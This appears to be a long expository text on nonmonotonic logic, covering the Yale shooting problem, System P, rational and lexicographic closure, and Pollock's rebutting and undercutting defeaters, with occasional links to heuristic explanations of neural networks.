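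Now we learn that Tweety is a penguin. If Tweety doesn't fly, ab₁ is true of Tweety and ab₂ is true of nothing. If Tweety flies, ab₂ is true of Tweety and ab₁ is true of nothing. Neither model is smaller than the other, so if we minimise the two predicates together, we can conclude only that Tweety is abnormal in one way or the other. McCarthy's remedy was to give the predicates priorities. If we minimise ab₂ first, we compare two models on ab₁ only when they agree on ab₂. Since ab₂ is true of Tweety in the model where Tweety flies and of nothing in the other, we reject the first model and conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

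Reversing the priorities gives the opposite conclusion, and the axioms don't determine which order is right. We prefer the penguin rule because it is more specific, but we have to supply that preference ourselves. The alternative is to add the axiom that penguins are abnormal birds, penguin(x) → ab₁(x). This works without priorities, but we must write out each such exception, as with semi-normal defaults.

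### The Yale shooting problem

The abnormality predicate seemed to solve the frame problem too. One axiom can express that facts normally persist. If fact f is true in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to event e in s, then f is still true after e. Minimising abnormality should then mean that things stay as they are unless some event changes them. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this at Yale on a very small story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. They used four axioms:

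1. The person is alive in the first situation, S₀.
2. After a load event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact persists through any event with respect to which it is not abnormal:

$$T(f,s) \wedge \neg ab(f,e,s) \to T(f,\text{result}(e,s)).$$

Here T(f, s) means that f is true in s, and result(e, s) is the situation after e happens in s. No axiom mentions waiting, so waiting should change nothing. The gun should still be loaded when it is fired, and the person should die.

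Hanks and McDermott found two minimal models.

| | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (S₀) | alive | alive |
| After loading (S₁) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting (S₂) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting (S₃) | dead | alive |
| Abnormality along the way | "alive" at the shot | "loaded" during the wait |

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This abnormality prevents another one at the shot, because firing an unloaded gun does nothing and "alive" persists normally. If we remove the abnormality during the wait, axiom 4 makes the gun loaded at S₂, and axiom 3 then forces an abnormality at the shot. In the intended model, the abnormality is at the shot. If we remove it, axiom 3 implies that the gun wasn't loaded at S₂, and since it was loaded at S₁, axiom 4 forces an abnormality during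 the wait. Each model has one abnormality over the course of the story, and neither abnormality is part of the other model, so both models are minimal.

Circumscription therefore supports only what the two models share, which is that the person is alive up to the shot and either alive or dead afterwards. Default logic gives the same result if we write the presumption of normality as the default true : ¬ab(f, e, s) / ¬ab(f, e, s), for any fact, event and situation. The theory then has one extension for each model. As Hanks and McDermott point out, it is hard to see what more a logic could conclude about Nixon from his being a Quaker and a Republican, but in the shooting story everybody knows which answer is right.

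They also noticed that the model we find depends on the order in which we reason. If we start at S₀ and assume normality one event at a time, we reach the intended model, but we reach the unwanted one if we start at S₃ by assuming that the person survived normally and then work out what must have been true earlier. Hector Geffner put the complaint in terms of cause and effect in ETAI's *Colloquium Actions and Change*, an online discussion. Our beliefs about the gun after the wait should not depend on whether someone fires it later, but under simple minimisation they do.

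### Preferring late changes

People usually follow the story forwards, so an obvious repair is to prefer models in which exceptions happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham called such models chronologically minimal. Kautz gave a circumscription formula for them in *The Logic of Persistence*, also published in 1986. To compare two models, we find the first moment at which their changes differ. One model is better if its changes at that moment are a proper subset of the other's, whatever happens afterwards. In the shooting story, the models first differ during the wait. Nothing changes then in the intended model, but the gun unloads in the unwanted one, so the intended model is better even though a death follows.

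Shoham (1986), in *Chronological Ignorance*, took a related approach that minimises what is *known* about each moment, starting from the earliest. For a restricted class of theories, which he called causal theories, this method always selects a single best model.

Kautz gave a counterexample to his own formula. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning, and at time 1000 he learns that it is gone. The formula implies that someone stole the car just before he learned this, but nothing in the story makes that more likely than a theft five minutes after he parked. Preferring late changes works when we predict effects from causes, because causes come first. When we reason back from an effect to its cause, it leads us to give the cause a time we have no evidence for.

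Preferring late changes also sometimes gets the cause wrong. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* describes a variant called the "murder mystery", in which we don't know whether the gun was loaded at the start. Someone fires it at Fred and then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. We would naturally conclude that the gun was loaded. But if we prefer late changes, we conclude that the gun was empty and that Fred died for no reason during the wait, because the wait comes after the shot.

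Preferring late changes also works badly for events with uncertain results. If someone spins a revolver's cylinder before firing, there may or may not still be a bullet in line with the barrel, but the preference assumes that the spin made no difference. The preference can also fail to select any model. If we know only that the gun will become unloaded at some time, with no limit on how late, then for every model there is a better one in which the gun stays loaded longer. No model is best, so Kautz's formula becomes inconsistent.

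Hanks and McDermott had a more general objection to repairs of this kind. Vladimir Lifschitz had devised a version of circumscription that can minimise abnormality in a chosen order, such as earliest first. Hanks and McDermott accepted that it could produce the right answer, but argued that the answer came entirely from the preference for late changes. In their view, people first decide which conclusions they want and then look for a formula that yields them, which makes such formulas "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". McCarthy had hoped for a single method that would suit any problem. If each domain needs its own preference, people most need a reason for that preference.

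### Minimising causes instead of changes

The order of events is a proxy for the order of causes, but the two don't always match. Suppose two switches control a light, which is on exactly when both switches are closed. One switch is closed and the light is off when someone closes the other. Either the light comes on, or the first switch springs open and the light stays off. Each outcome involves one further change at the same moment, so we can't choose between them by counting changes or by preferring late ones. We choose correctly because we know that switches control lights, and the statement "on exactly when both are closed" doesn't express that.

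In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) therefore wrote the causal connections into the axioms. In outline, the axioms state that loading causes the gun to be loaded, that shooting causes "alive" to become false, and that shooting succeeds only if the gun is loaded. They also state that a fact changes only if a successful action causes it to change. The reasoner then minimises the lists of causes and preconditions instead of minimising changes.

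This removes the trade-off in the shooting problem. The gun can unload during the wait only if waiting is on the list of causes. In Hanks and McDermott's version, an exception during the wait avoids an exception at the shot. Here, adding waiting to the list doesn't remove anything else from it, because "shooting causes death" is on the list whether or not this shot succeeds. The smallest list therefore has no entry for waiting, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. This approach also gives the right answer to the murder mystery. Since waiting doesn't cause death, the shot must have succeeded, so the gun must have been loaded.

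The parked car is harder to explain. If waiting is the only event in the story, we have to add "waiting causes cars to disappear" to the list of causes to account for the missing car. With no preconditions for waiting, the car would then disappear in the first moment of waiting, which is as arbitrary a date as Kautz's. What actually happened is a theft that isn't in the story. A list of causes covers what each kind of event does, so we need another way to allow for unrecorded events.

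### Listing everything that could change a fact

The remaining reply gives up minimisation for the frame problem. For each fact, someone writes down every way in which it could change. An example is "if the gun was loaded and now isn't, someone unloaded it". This is called explanation closure, because the list of possible explanations for a change is closed. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined such statements with the effects of actions into what he called successor-state axioms, one for each fact:

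$$F(\text{result}(e,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(e,s) \vee \big(F(s) \wedge \neg\gamma_F^{-}(e,s)\big).$$

Here γ⁺ lists the conditions under which event e makes F true, and γ⁻ lists those under which it makes F false. So F is true after an event exactly when the event made it true, or it was true already and the event didn't make it false. For the shooting story, with an "unload" event added, we get

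$$\begin{aligned}
\text{loaded}(\text{result}(e,s)) &\leftrightarrow e = \text{load} \vee \big(\text{loaded}(s) \wedge e \neq \text{unload}\big)\\
\text{alive}(\text{result}(e,s)) &\leftrightarrow \text{alive}(s) \wedge \neg\big(e = \text{shoot} \wedge \text{loaded}(s)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Loading makes the gun loaded. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun is still loaded at S₂, and the shot kills. Each step is an ordinary deduction, and there is no second model to exclude. We can also reason backwards from the axioms. In the murder mystery, Fred was alive at the start and dead at the end, and only a shot from a loaded gun could have killed him. With m facts we need m axioms instead of up to m × n, although each axiom must mention every event that affects its fact.

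For the car, we can write that it stays parked unless someone drives, tows or steals it. If it has gone, one of those things happened, and the axiom gives no reason to prefer one time over another. But the basic version of Reiter's approach, which he called "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title of his paper, can't express this conclusion because it assumes we know the whole sequence of events. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list hidden events among the things this version of the situation calculus leaves out. The basic version also works only for events with definite results. When Craig Boutilier and Nir Friedman extended the approach to events with uncertain results, they had to give up some of its main intuitions.

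The drawback is that someone has to assert that each list is complete. Suppose the gunpowder is wet, so that a shot from a loaded gun kills nobody. On the abnormality approach, we could add this exception and withdraw the conclusion that the person dies. With successor-state axioms, the person's survival contradicts the axiom for "alive", and someone has to rewrite it. This is the qualification problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* discusses a similar case, in which moving an object normally leaves its colour unchanged, but not if someone moves it into a pot of paint. People should be able to draw ordinary conclusions about moving things even if they haven't thought of this exception.

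Later researchers therefore kept both ideas but separated them. They first circumscribe the list of causes and the list of events that happened, presuming that both are complete, and then work out what persists. The presumption stays defeasible, because anyone can add a cause or an event, but a reasoner can no longer avoid one exception by inventing another elsewhere. Minimising exceptions gives the intended answers here because the axioms already state what causes what.

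Circumscription has the same basic difficulty with heuristic explanations as default logic, since a network's weights and input distribution leave no choice of models to minimise over. But the shooting problem also applies to someone partway through an analysis who wants to presume as few correlations as possible. If the evidence forces at least one correlation, there may be several places to put it, and counting correlations won't show which is right. A network does have an order of computation, since each layer's values depend on those of earlier layers. Presuming independence from the input forwards is like following the shooting story from S₀. Reasoning back from a strange output to the component responsible is more like looking for the thief, and preferring late exceptions would mean blaming the last component that could have gone wrong.

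## Rules that defeasible consequence should obey

Default logic and circumscription both give up monotonicity, but that doesn't tell us much about how they behave. In the early 1980s researchers mostly compared systems on examples such as Tweety, but two systems that agreed on one example could disagree on another. In 1985 the logician Dov Gabbay proposed studying the relation between premises and conclusions directly, and asked which rules it must obey to count as a logic. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor built on his answer in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990) with six rules that they called System P, for "preferential".

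### System P

Each rule concerns statements of the form A |~ B, read as "if A, normally B". Someone who accepts such a statement is willing to conclude B on learning A, even if A doesn't guarantee B.

- Reflexivity: A |~ A. If it rains, normally it rains.
- Left logical equivalence: if A |~ C, and B is logically equivalent to A, then B |~ C. Whatever normally follows from "cold and wet" also normally follows from "wet and cold".
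- Right weakening: if A |~ B, and C follows deductively from B, then A |~ C. If Ann is late, she has normally missed the 8:15 train, so she has normally missed a train.
- And: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A |~ B ∧ C. If on Sundays the shop is normally shut and the street is normally quiet, then on Sundays the two normally go together.
- Or: if A |~ C and B |~ C, then A ∨ B |~ C. If the party is normally great when John comes, and normally great when Cathy comes, it is normally great when at least one of them comes.
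- Cautious monotonicity: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A ∧ B |~ C. If we expect rain tonight and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, we should still expect Fireball to win if it does rain.

These six rules imply another, called Cut: if A |~ B and A ∧ B |~ C, then A |~ C. Cut and cautious monotonicity together mean that learning something we already expected changes none of our conclusions. Circumscription obeys all six rules, at least when every model is finite. Default logic violates Or in the case of Smith, who is Amish or Quaker, and violates cautious monotonicity in Makinson's two-rule theory.

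Kraus and colleagues left out transitivity, the rule that A |~ B and B |~ C give A |~ C, because it would restore monotonicity. A penguin is a bird and birds normally fly, so transitivity would imply that penguins normally fly. Kraus and colleagues also rejected contraposition, which turns A |~ B into ¬B |~ ¬A, for the same reason.

System P already handles Tweety. Suppose that penguins are normally birds, that penguins normally don't fly and that birds normally do. Cautious monotonicity gives penguin ∧ bird |~ ¬flies, and no derivation gives the opposite conclusion. With circumscription we had to supply a priority to get this result. We can also derive that birds are normally not penguins:

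1. A bird that is a penguin normally doesn't fly, so it normally fits the statement "if it is a penguin, it doesn't fly". A bird that isn't a penguin fits the statement trivially. By Or, birds in general normally fit it.
2. Birds normally fly, so by And, a bird normally flies and also fits the statement.
3. Anything that flies and fits the statement is not a penguin, so by right weakening, bird |~ ¬penguin.

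### Preferential models

Kraus and colleagues proved that a consequence relation obeys these rules exactly when some preferential model defines it. A preferential model has a set of states and a strict partial order of them by normality. Each state is assigned a world, which makes every sentence true or false. A |~ B holds in the model if B is true in all the most normal states where A is true. The order must also be smooth, which means that for any sentence A, each state where A is true is either one of the most normal such states or less normal than one of them. This excludes endless chains of ever more normal states, like the one that made Kautz's formula inconsistent.

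By the representation theorem, a consequence relation obeys System P if and only if some preferential model defines it. We can prove that every model obeys the rules by checking them one at a time. For cautious monotonicity, suppose that B and C are true in all the most normal A-states, and let s be one of the most normal states where A and B are both true. If s weren't also a most normal A-state, smoothness would provide a most normal A-state below it. B would be true there too, which contradicts the choice of s. So s is a most normal A-state, and C is true in it. The other half of the proof is harder, and constructs a model from any relation that obeys the rules.

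With the theorem, we can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from a set of rules by finding one model where the rules hold and the conclusion fails. For example, suppose the only rule is "birds normally fly" and a model has two states. The more normal state has a brown bird that flies, and the other has a green bird that doesn't. The rule holds in this model but "green birds normally fly" does not, so System P can't derive the second from the first.

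### High probabilities and how doubt adds up

The philosopher Ernest Adams had arrived at the same rules in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975) by studying "if" sentences and their probabilities. He read A |~ B as a claim that the conditional probability P(B | A) is very high. On his definition, some premises entail a conclusion if we can push its probability as close to 1 as we like by making theirs high enough. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every probability function that gives positive probability to the "if" part of each statement,

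$$\text{if } P(B_i \mid A_i) \ge 1-\delta \text{ for every premise } A_i \mathrel{|\!\sim} B_i, \text{ then } P(B \mid A) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

For a finite set of premises that can all be highly probable together, this gives exactly the conclusions of System P.

Adams also found a bound for probabilities that are not close to 1. The uncertainty of A |~ B is 1 − P(B | A). When a conclusion follows in his logic, its uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Two premises with probability 0.95 have an uncertainty of 0.05 each, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. The rule And can reach this limit. If the shop is open on 5 Sundays out of 100 and the street is noisy on 5 other Sundays, the shop is shut and the street quiet on only 90. The lowest probability that Cut can give is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, and the lowest for cautious monotonicity is 90/95, about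 0.947.

"Normally" can't mean "with a probability of at least 0.95", because the rules And, Cut and cautious monotonicity would all fail. Kraus and colleagues point out that Cut and cautious monotonicity fail for any fixed threshold below 1. With twenty premises at 0.95, the uncertainties add up to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The lottery paradox arises in the same way. A heuristic explanation of a neural network may presume independence at thousands of steps. If we treated each presumption as a premise with probability 0.999, the bound would guarantee nothing after a thousand of them.

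### Rational monotonicity

System P has nothing to say about green birds, which is too cautious for most purposes, since nothing suggests that colour affects flight. Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, argued that a sensible relation should also obey rational monotonicity:

$$\text{if } A \mathrel{|\!\sim} C \text{ and } A \mathrel{|\!\not\sim} \neg B, \text{ then } A \wedge B \mathrel{|\!\sim} C.$$

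In other words, new information should make us withdraw a conclusion only if we expected that information to be false. Suppose we expect a great party, but wouldn't expect one if we knew that Peter was coming. Then we should expect Peter not to come.

Circumscription breaks this rule. Suppose we minimise the number of special things and hold fixed which things are beautiful. With no other information, we conclude that a certain vase is not special. We lose that conclusion if we learn that the vase is special exactly when it is beautiful, because it may be beautiful. We also lose it if we learn instead that the vase is special exactly when it is *not* beautiful. One of those two statements must be true, so the original conclusion depended on our not knowing which one.

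Rational monotonicity corresponds to ranked models, in which every state has a rank and a lower rank means a more normal state. Any two states in a ranked model are therefore either tied or one is more normal than the other, whereas two states in a preferential model may be incomparable. Lehmann and Magidor proved that a relation obeys System P and rational monotonicity if and only if some ranked model defines it.

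Ranks also have a reading in terms of probability. Let ε be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n, and make each rank ε times as probable as the rank below it. A |~ B then means that P(¬B | A) is zero or infinitesimal. Rational monotonicity follows from one line of arithmetic:

$$P(\neg C \mid A \wedge B) \le \frac{P(\neg C \mid A)}{P(B \mid A)}.$$

If A |~ C, the numerator is zero or infinitesimal. If we also don't expect ¬B, the denominator is not infinitesimal, so the fraction is zero or infinitesimal and A ∧ B |~ C. Adams's relation doesn't obey rational monotonicity because he required a conclusion to hold for every suitable probability function, whereas here we use just one.

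### Rational closure

Rational monotonicity doesn't determine what follows from a given set of rules. If birds normally fly, we must accept either that green birds normally fly or that birds are normally not green, but the postulate doesn't tell us which. We might try accepting only what holds in every rational relation that contains our rules. Lehmann and Magidor proved that this leads straight back to System P. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their solution as this intersection, which their theorem rules out.)

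They instead chose the ranked model in which every state is as normal as the rules allow, and called the result rational closure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published the same construction in 1990 under the name System Z. We can compute the rational closure of four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly.

1. Treat the rules as if-then statements without exceptions, and find the rules whose "if" part contradicts them. A penguin would have to fly and not fly, so both penguin rules are exceptional. A bird that flies, has wings and isn't a penguin causes no contradiction, so the bird rules have rank 0.
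2. Set the bird rules aside and test the remaining rules in the same way. A flightless bird can be a penguin without contradiction, so the penguin rules have rank 1.
3. No rules are left, so the procedure stops.

A state has rank 0 if it breaks no rule. Otherwise, its rank is one more than that of the highest-ranked rule it breaks.

| Rank | Rules | States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | birds fly; birds have wings | birds that fly, have wings and are not penguins; things that are neither birds nor penguins |
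| 1 | penguins are birds; penguins do not fly | other non-penguin birds; penguins that are flightless birds, with or without wings |
| 2 | none | penguins that fly or are not birds |

We accept a conclusion if the lowest rank at which it is true, given what we know, is below the lowest rank at which it is false, and we accept its negation if the order is reversed.

| We know that it is | Does it follow that | Rank if true | Rank if false | Answer |
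|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bird | it flies? | 0 | 1 | it flies |
| a green bird | it flies? | 0 | 1 | it flies |
| a bird | it is a penguin? | 1 | 0 | it is not a penguin |
| a penguin | it flies? | 2 | 1 | it does not fly |
| a black penguin | it flies? | 2 | 1 | it does not fly |
| a penguin | it has wings? | 1 | 1 | no conclusion |

Colour no longer matters, as we wanted, and the more specific rule about penguins automatically takes precedence. The method also takes fairly little computation. For n rules, it needs at most about n² checks that a set of sentences is consistent.

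### The drowning problem

In the last line of the table, rational closure fails to conclude that penguins have wings. Penguins are exceptional because they don't fly, and nothing in the four rules connects flying with having wings. But "birds have wings" has rank 0, and rational closure doesn't apply rank-0 rules to anything exceptional. Salem Benferhat and colleagues named this the drowning problem in 1993, because a single exception drowns all the other properties a penguin would inherit from birds.

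Lehmann and Magidor defended the result with an example about Swedes. Most Swedes are tall and most are blond, but rational closure doesn't lead us to expect that Jon, a short Swede, is blond. If we later find out that most short Swedes are blond, we can add a rule for them. But if the system had already assumed that short Swedes are normally blond and we found that only half are, we couldn't correct it, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false too. This argument depends on the language they chose, which lets us state that something is normally so but not deny it. If we could write "it is not the case that short Swedes are normally blond", we could cancel the unwanted conclusion.

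A better reason for caution is that something exceptional in one way is often exceptional in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule that birds have strong forelimb muscles. If we learn that Tweety doesn't fly, we should hesitate to apply this rule, because weak muscles may be the reason. The encyclopedia reports a growing consensus that, because of such cases, logicians should not "solve" the drowning problem. I think that goes too far, since the same caution would stop us from concluding that Tweety lays eggs. Robert Koons proposed in 2017 that whether we draw such conclusions should depend on whether the properties are causally related, but the four rules contain no causal information.

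Lehmann (1995), in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, traced the disagreement to two readings of "birds fly". If it means that *typical* birds fly, the generalisations about birds don't cover a penguin, because it isn't a typical bird. If it means that we should presume a bird flies unless there is evidence against it, each generalisation applies until evidence contradicts that particular one. Rational closure fits the first reading. For the second, Lehmann defined lexicographic closure, which Benferhat and colleagues had arrived at independently.

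This method keeps as many rules as possible. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) describes it as counting the kept rules rank by rank, starting with the most specific. For a penguin, we have to drop at least one of the four rules. If we drop "birds fly", we keep both rules of rank 1 and one of rank 0. If we drop either penguin rule instead, we keep only one rule of rank 1, which is worse no matter how many rank-0 rules we keep. So we drop "birds fly", and the remaining rules imply that the penguin has wings and doesn't fly. The resulting relation still obeys rational monotonicity.

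A drawback of the lexicographic closure is that its conclusions depend on how we write the rules. Suppose we replace the two bird rules with one, "birds fly and have wings". The two versions are equivalent in System P, by And and right weakening. But since penguins don't fly, we now have to drop the whole combined rule for a penguin, so we can no longer conclude that it has wings. Counting rules also means that a larger number of them can override a smaller number. If we add to the Nixon example that Californians are normally not pacifists, there are two rules against one, and we conclude that Nixon, who was also a Californian, was not a pacifist. Ranking defaults by maximum entropy is a related method that can give different answers. Computing the lexicographic closure is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

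Lehmann called the principle behind his method the presumption of independence, a name that Christiano and colleagues later used for theirs. For Lehmann, it means that something atypical in one respect should still count as typical in others unless we have a reason to think otherwise. A heuristic explanation needs this principle too, because if finding one correlation between two neurons cancelled every other presumption about the network, there would be no estimate left to revise. But the Tweety example also applies, since two correlations may have a common cause.

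### Stalnaker's composers

Rational monotonicity remains controversial, largely because of a counterexample that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published in 1994. It concerns three composers, and for simplicity, we can assume that each was either French or Italian.

1. We believe, defeasibly, that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French.
2. We learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. Either both were Italian or both were French, and we can't tell which. Nothing we have learned concerns Satie, so we still conclude that he was French.
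3. Verdi may now have been French, so we can't rule out that Verdi and Satie were compatriots.
4. By rational monotonicity, if we go on to learn that Verdi and Satie *were* compatriots, we should still conclude that Satie was French.
5. But then all three were compatriots, and they may all have been Italian. We should therefore suspend judgement about Satie, which contradicts step 4.

Rational closure and the lexicographic closure both obey rational monotonicity, so each has to reject one of these steps. If we write the three beliefs as separate rules, rational closure rejects step 2. The news about Verdi and Bizet makes the situation exceptional, so we also lose our belief about Satie (the drowning problem). The lexicographic closure accepts step 2 but rejects step 5. If all three were French, we were wrong only about Verdi, but if all three were Italian, we were wrong about both Bizet and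 Satie. The lexicographic closure favors fewer errors, so it concludes that they were French.

Assigning probabilities helps to decide between steps 4 and 5. If each belief had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then after learning that all three were compatriots we should favour "all French" by 99 to 1. But if the chance of being wrong about Verdi were one in a million, and the other chances stayed at 1%, we should favour "all Italian" by about 100 to 1. Someone with the second set of probabilities would never have reached step 3, because they would have concluded that Verdi and Bizet were both Italian as soon as they heard the two were compatriots. Stalnaker's reasoner accepts step 3 and still suspends judgement at step 5, which makes sense for someone who hasn't decided how sure they are about Verdi compared with the others. Rational monotonicity suits a reasoner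 who can rank any two possible errors, which people often can't do.

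## Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

System P relates premises to conclusions without representing the reasoning between them. John Pollock's theory represents each step of that reasoning separately, so an objection to one step affects only the conclusions that depend on it.

Some reasons are conclusive, which means that they entail their conclusions. A prima facie reason only creates a presumption that its conclusion is true, and a defeater is a consideration that removes this presumption. For example, the fact that a vase looks red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater for a prima facie reason P and its conclusion Q:

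- A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that Q is false. The vase looks red, but the potter says that she glazed it white.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were true. The vase looks red, but it is standing under a red light, and red lights can make things look red when they are not.

An undercutter supports the claim that P does not guarantee Q, which Pollock writes as P ⊗ Q.

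The red light gives us no reason to think the vase is white, because red vases look red under red light too. We should stop relying on the vase's appearance and go back to whatever we believed before we looked. If we knew the potter makes mostly red vases, we can still expect this one to be red.

Default logic can express an undercutter in a rule's justification, as in looks red : red ∧ ¬red light / red. Circumscription can treat the red light as an abnormality. But some systems can't express undercutters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of semantic inheritance networks, diagrams that link individuals to the kinds they belong to. In such a network, only information about an elephant's actual colour can block the inference from its apparent colour.

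### Undercutting and probability

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, describe undercutting as a case of screening off. A defeater D screens off the evidence E from the hypothesis H if E makes no difference to the probability of H once we know D. A pure undercutter also has no bearing on H by itself:

$$P(H \mid E \wedge D) = P(H \mid D) = P(H).$$

Suppose that 30% of a factory's widgets are red. In white light, 98% of the red widgets look red, and so do 2% of the others. In red light, all the widgets look red. An inspector is right about a widget's colour 90% of the time, and the inspector's errors are independent of ours.

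| What else we learn | Chance that the widget is red, before we look | Chance after it looks red |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (the light is white) | 30% | 95% |
| the light is red | 30% | 30% |
| the inspector says that it is not red | 5% | 70% |

The undercutter lowers the final probability more than the rebutter does, so we can't tell the two apart by how much they lower it. They differ in the middle column. The inspector's report counts against the widget being red even if we never look at the widget, but the red light doesn't.

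Many defeaters are less pure than this. If the factory uses red lights only in the bay for white widgets, the light is also a reason to think that the widget is white. Screening off can also happen without undercutting. A falling barometer leads us to expect a storm, but if we learn from the weather service that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer adds nothing. It is still reliable, but we have learned directly what it was indicating. In this case P(H | D) is higher than P(H), so the equation above excludes it, but the probabilities don't explain why the evidence stopped mattering, and for that we need to know what causes what.

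### Justified so far, and warranted in the end

We might find out about the red light only after judging the vase's colour. Or, like the detective with the case file, we might already have known that the room has a red lamp and that red lamps make things look red, but not have put the two facts together.

A person's justification for a belief therefore depends on both their information and how far they have reasoned about it. A belief is justified at a given stage of reasoning if the person has built an argument for it and no argument built so far defeats that argument. Pollock calls a belief warranted if it would be justified once all possible relevant reasoning was complete. A justified belief may be unwarranted because nobody has found the defeater yet. A claim can also be warranted before anybody has built the argument for it.

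Justification at a stage is more useful than warrant for a heuristic explanation of a neural network. Warrant depends on all possible reasoning about the weights, which would include calculating the network's average behaviour exactly, so the only warranted estimate would be the exact answer.

### Computing which arguments stand

Pollock records a person's reasoning in an inference graph. Each node stands for a conclusion together with the argument for it, so two arguments for the same conclusion get two nodes. Support links connect a conclusion to the nodes it was inferred from, and defeat links connect a defeater to the node it defeats. A node with neither kind of link leading to it is an initial node.

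A status assignment labels nodes as defeated or undefeated according to three rules:

1. Every initial node is undefeated.
2. A node is undefeated exactly when all the nodes it was inferred from are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
3. A node is defeated exactly when some node it was inferred from is defeated or some defeater of it is undefeated.

An assignment may leave nodes blank only if no larger assignment that follows the rules contains it. A person is justified in believing a conclusion if its node is undefeated in *every* status assignment.

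Suppose that Ann tells us about the red light, and Ben then tells us that Ann says such things at random.

| Node | Inferred from | Defeated by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The vase looks red | | | undefeated |
| 2. The vase is red | 1 | 4 | undefeated |
| 3. Ann says that the light is red | | | undefeated |
| 4. The light is red, so the vase's look guarantees nothing | 3 | 6 | defeated |
| 5. Ben says that Ann talks at random | | | undefeated |
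| 6. Ann's word guarantees nothing | 5 | | undefeated |

Before Ben speaks, the graph contains only nodes 1 to 4. Node 4 has no defeater, so it is undefeated and defeats node 2. Ben's remark adds node 6, which defeats node 4, and node 2 becomes undefeated again. This is called reinstatement. We can again believe that the vase is red, even though Ben told us nothing about the vase.

In collective defeat, arguments defeat one another and nothing outside the group decides between them. Suppose Smith says that it is raining, Jones says that it isn't, and we trust them equally. Smith's claim is undefeated in one status assignment and Jones's is undefeated in another, so we are justified in believing neither. Pollock thinks that a credulous reasoner, who would pick one of the claims, confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. We can pick at random between two picnic sites that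 seem equally good. But if a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, and treating the wrong one is worse than doing nothing, the doctor shouldn't pick. A credulous doctor would handle the diagnosis like the choice of picnic site, picking a disease at random and then treating it.

Status assignments also keep a disagreement from affecting unrelated beliefs. We can deduce anything from "it is raining" and "it is not raining" together, including the denial of some unrelated belief. In Pollock's earlier theory, the argument for that denial had the same inconclusive status as the claims it came from, which was enough to cast doubt on the unrelated belief. But no status assignment accepts both claims about the rain, so the argument is now defeated in all of them and no longer casts doubt on that belief.

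An argument can also defeat itself. Suppose Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, and we know that he becomes unreliable around pink elephants. His statement gives us reason to believe that the elephant looks pink, and therefore that it is pink. But if it is pink, we lose our reason for trusting his statement. Labelling "the elephant looks pink" undefeated makes it defeated, and labelling it defeated makes it undefeated. Pollock's method gives it neither label, so we don't believe it, but we keep our other beliefs. Default logic has no extension in this case, so the self-defeating argument disrupts every other conclusion too.

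Blanks also appear when the defeaters form a cycle of odd length. Suppose Jones says Smith is unreliable, Smith says Robinson is, and Robinson says Jones is. If we accept what Jones says, we have to reject what Smith says and accept what Robinson says, which means rejecting what Jones says. With four people in the circle, there would be two complete assignments. We suspend judgement in both cases, but for different reasons, and Pollock (2001) admits in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* that this "has always bothered" him. The same cycles are also a problem for Phan Minh Dung's generalisation, which keeps only the arguments and the attacks between them.

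### The lottery and the book

Pollock treats Kyburg's lottery paradox as large-scale collective defeat. Each of the million tickets has a 0.999999 chance of losing, which is a prima facie reason to believe that it will lose (Pollock calls this inference the statistical syllogism). But one ticket has to win, so if the other 999,999 lose, the remaining one must win. For each ticket, then, there is an argument that it will lose and an equally strong argument that it will win. There are a million status assignments, each with a different winner, so no ticket loses in all of them.

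Some researchers, including Kyburg, hold that we may still believe of any one ticket that it will lose. Pollock objects that if we were justified in believing this, and not just that the ticket will very probably lose, buying it would be irrational however large the prize. Yet if a ticket costs one dollar and is worth a thousand dollars on average because the prize is a billion dollars, we should buy it.

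The paradox also threatens our reason for believing that the lottery exists, such as a newspaper report. If every ticket loses, the report is false, so our reasons for expecting each ticket to lose seem to add up to an argument against the report. But these reasons depend on the report, and no status assignment accepts all million conclusions at once, so the argument against the report is defeated in every assignment. Circumscription without priorities gets this wrong, because rejecting the report is one way to minimise abnormality.

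A similar paradox leads to general scepticism. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who is confident of every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. If this is collective defeat too, the author should give up every claim. Pollock shows how far the problem extends with colour vision. Suppose that it is 99.9% reliable and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 10,000 judgements is then

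$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

This reasoning would defeat every colour judgement, since each one belongs to some set of 10,000. It would also defeat any other kind of judgement that is less than perfectly reliable.

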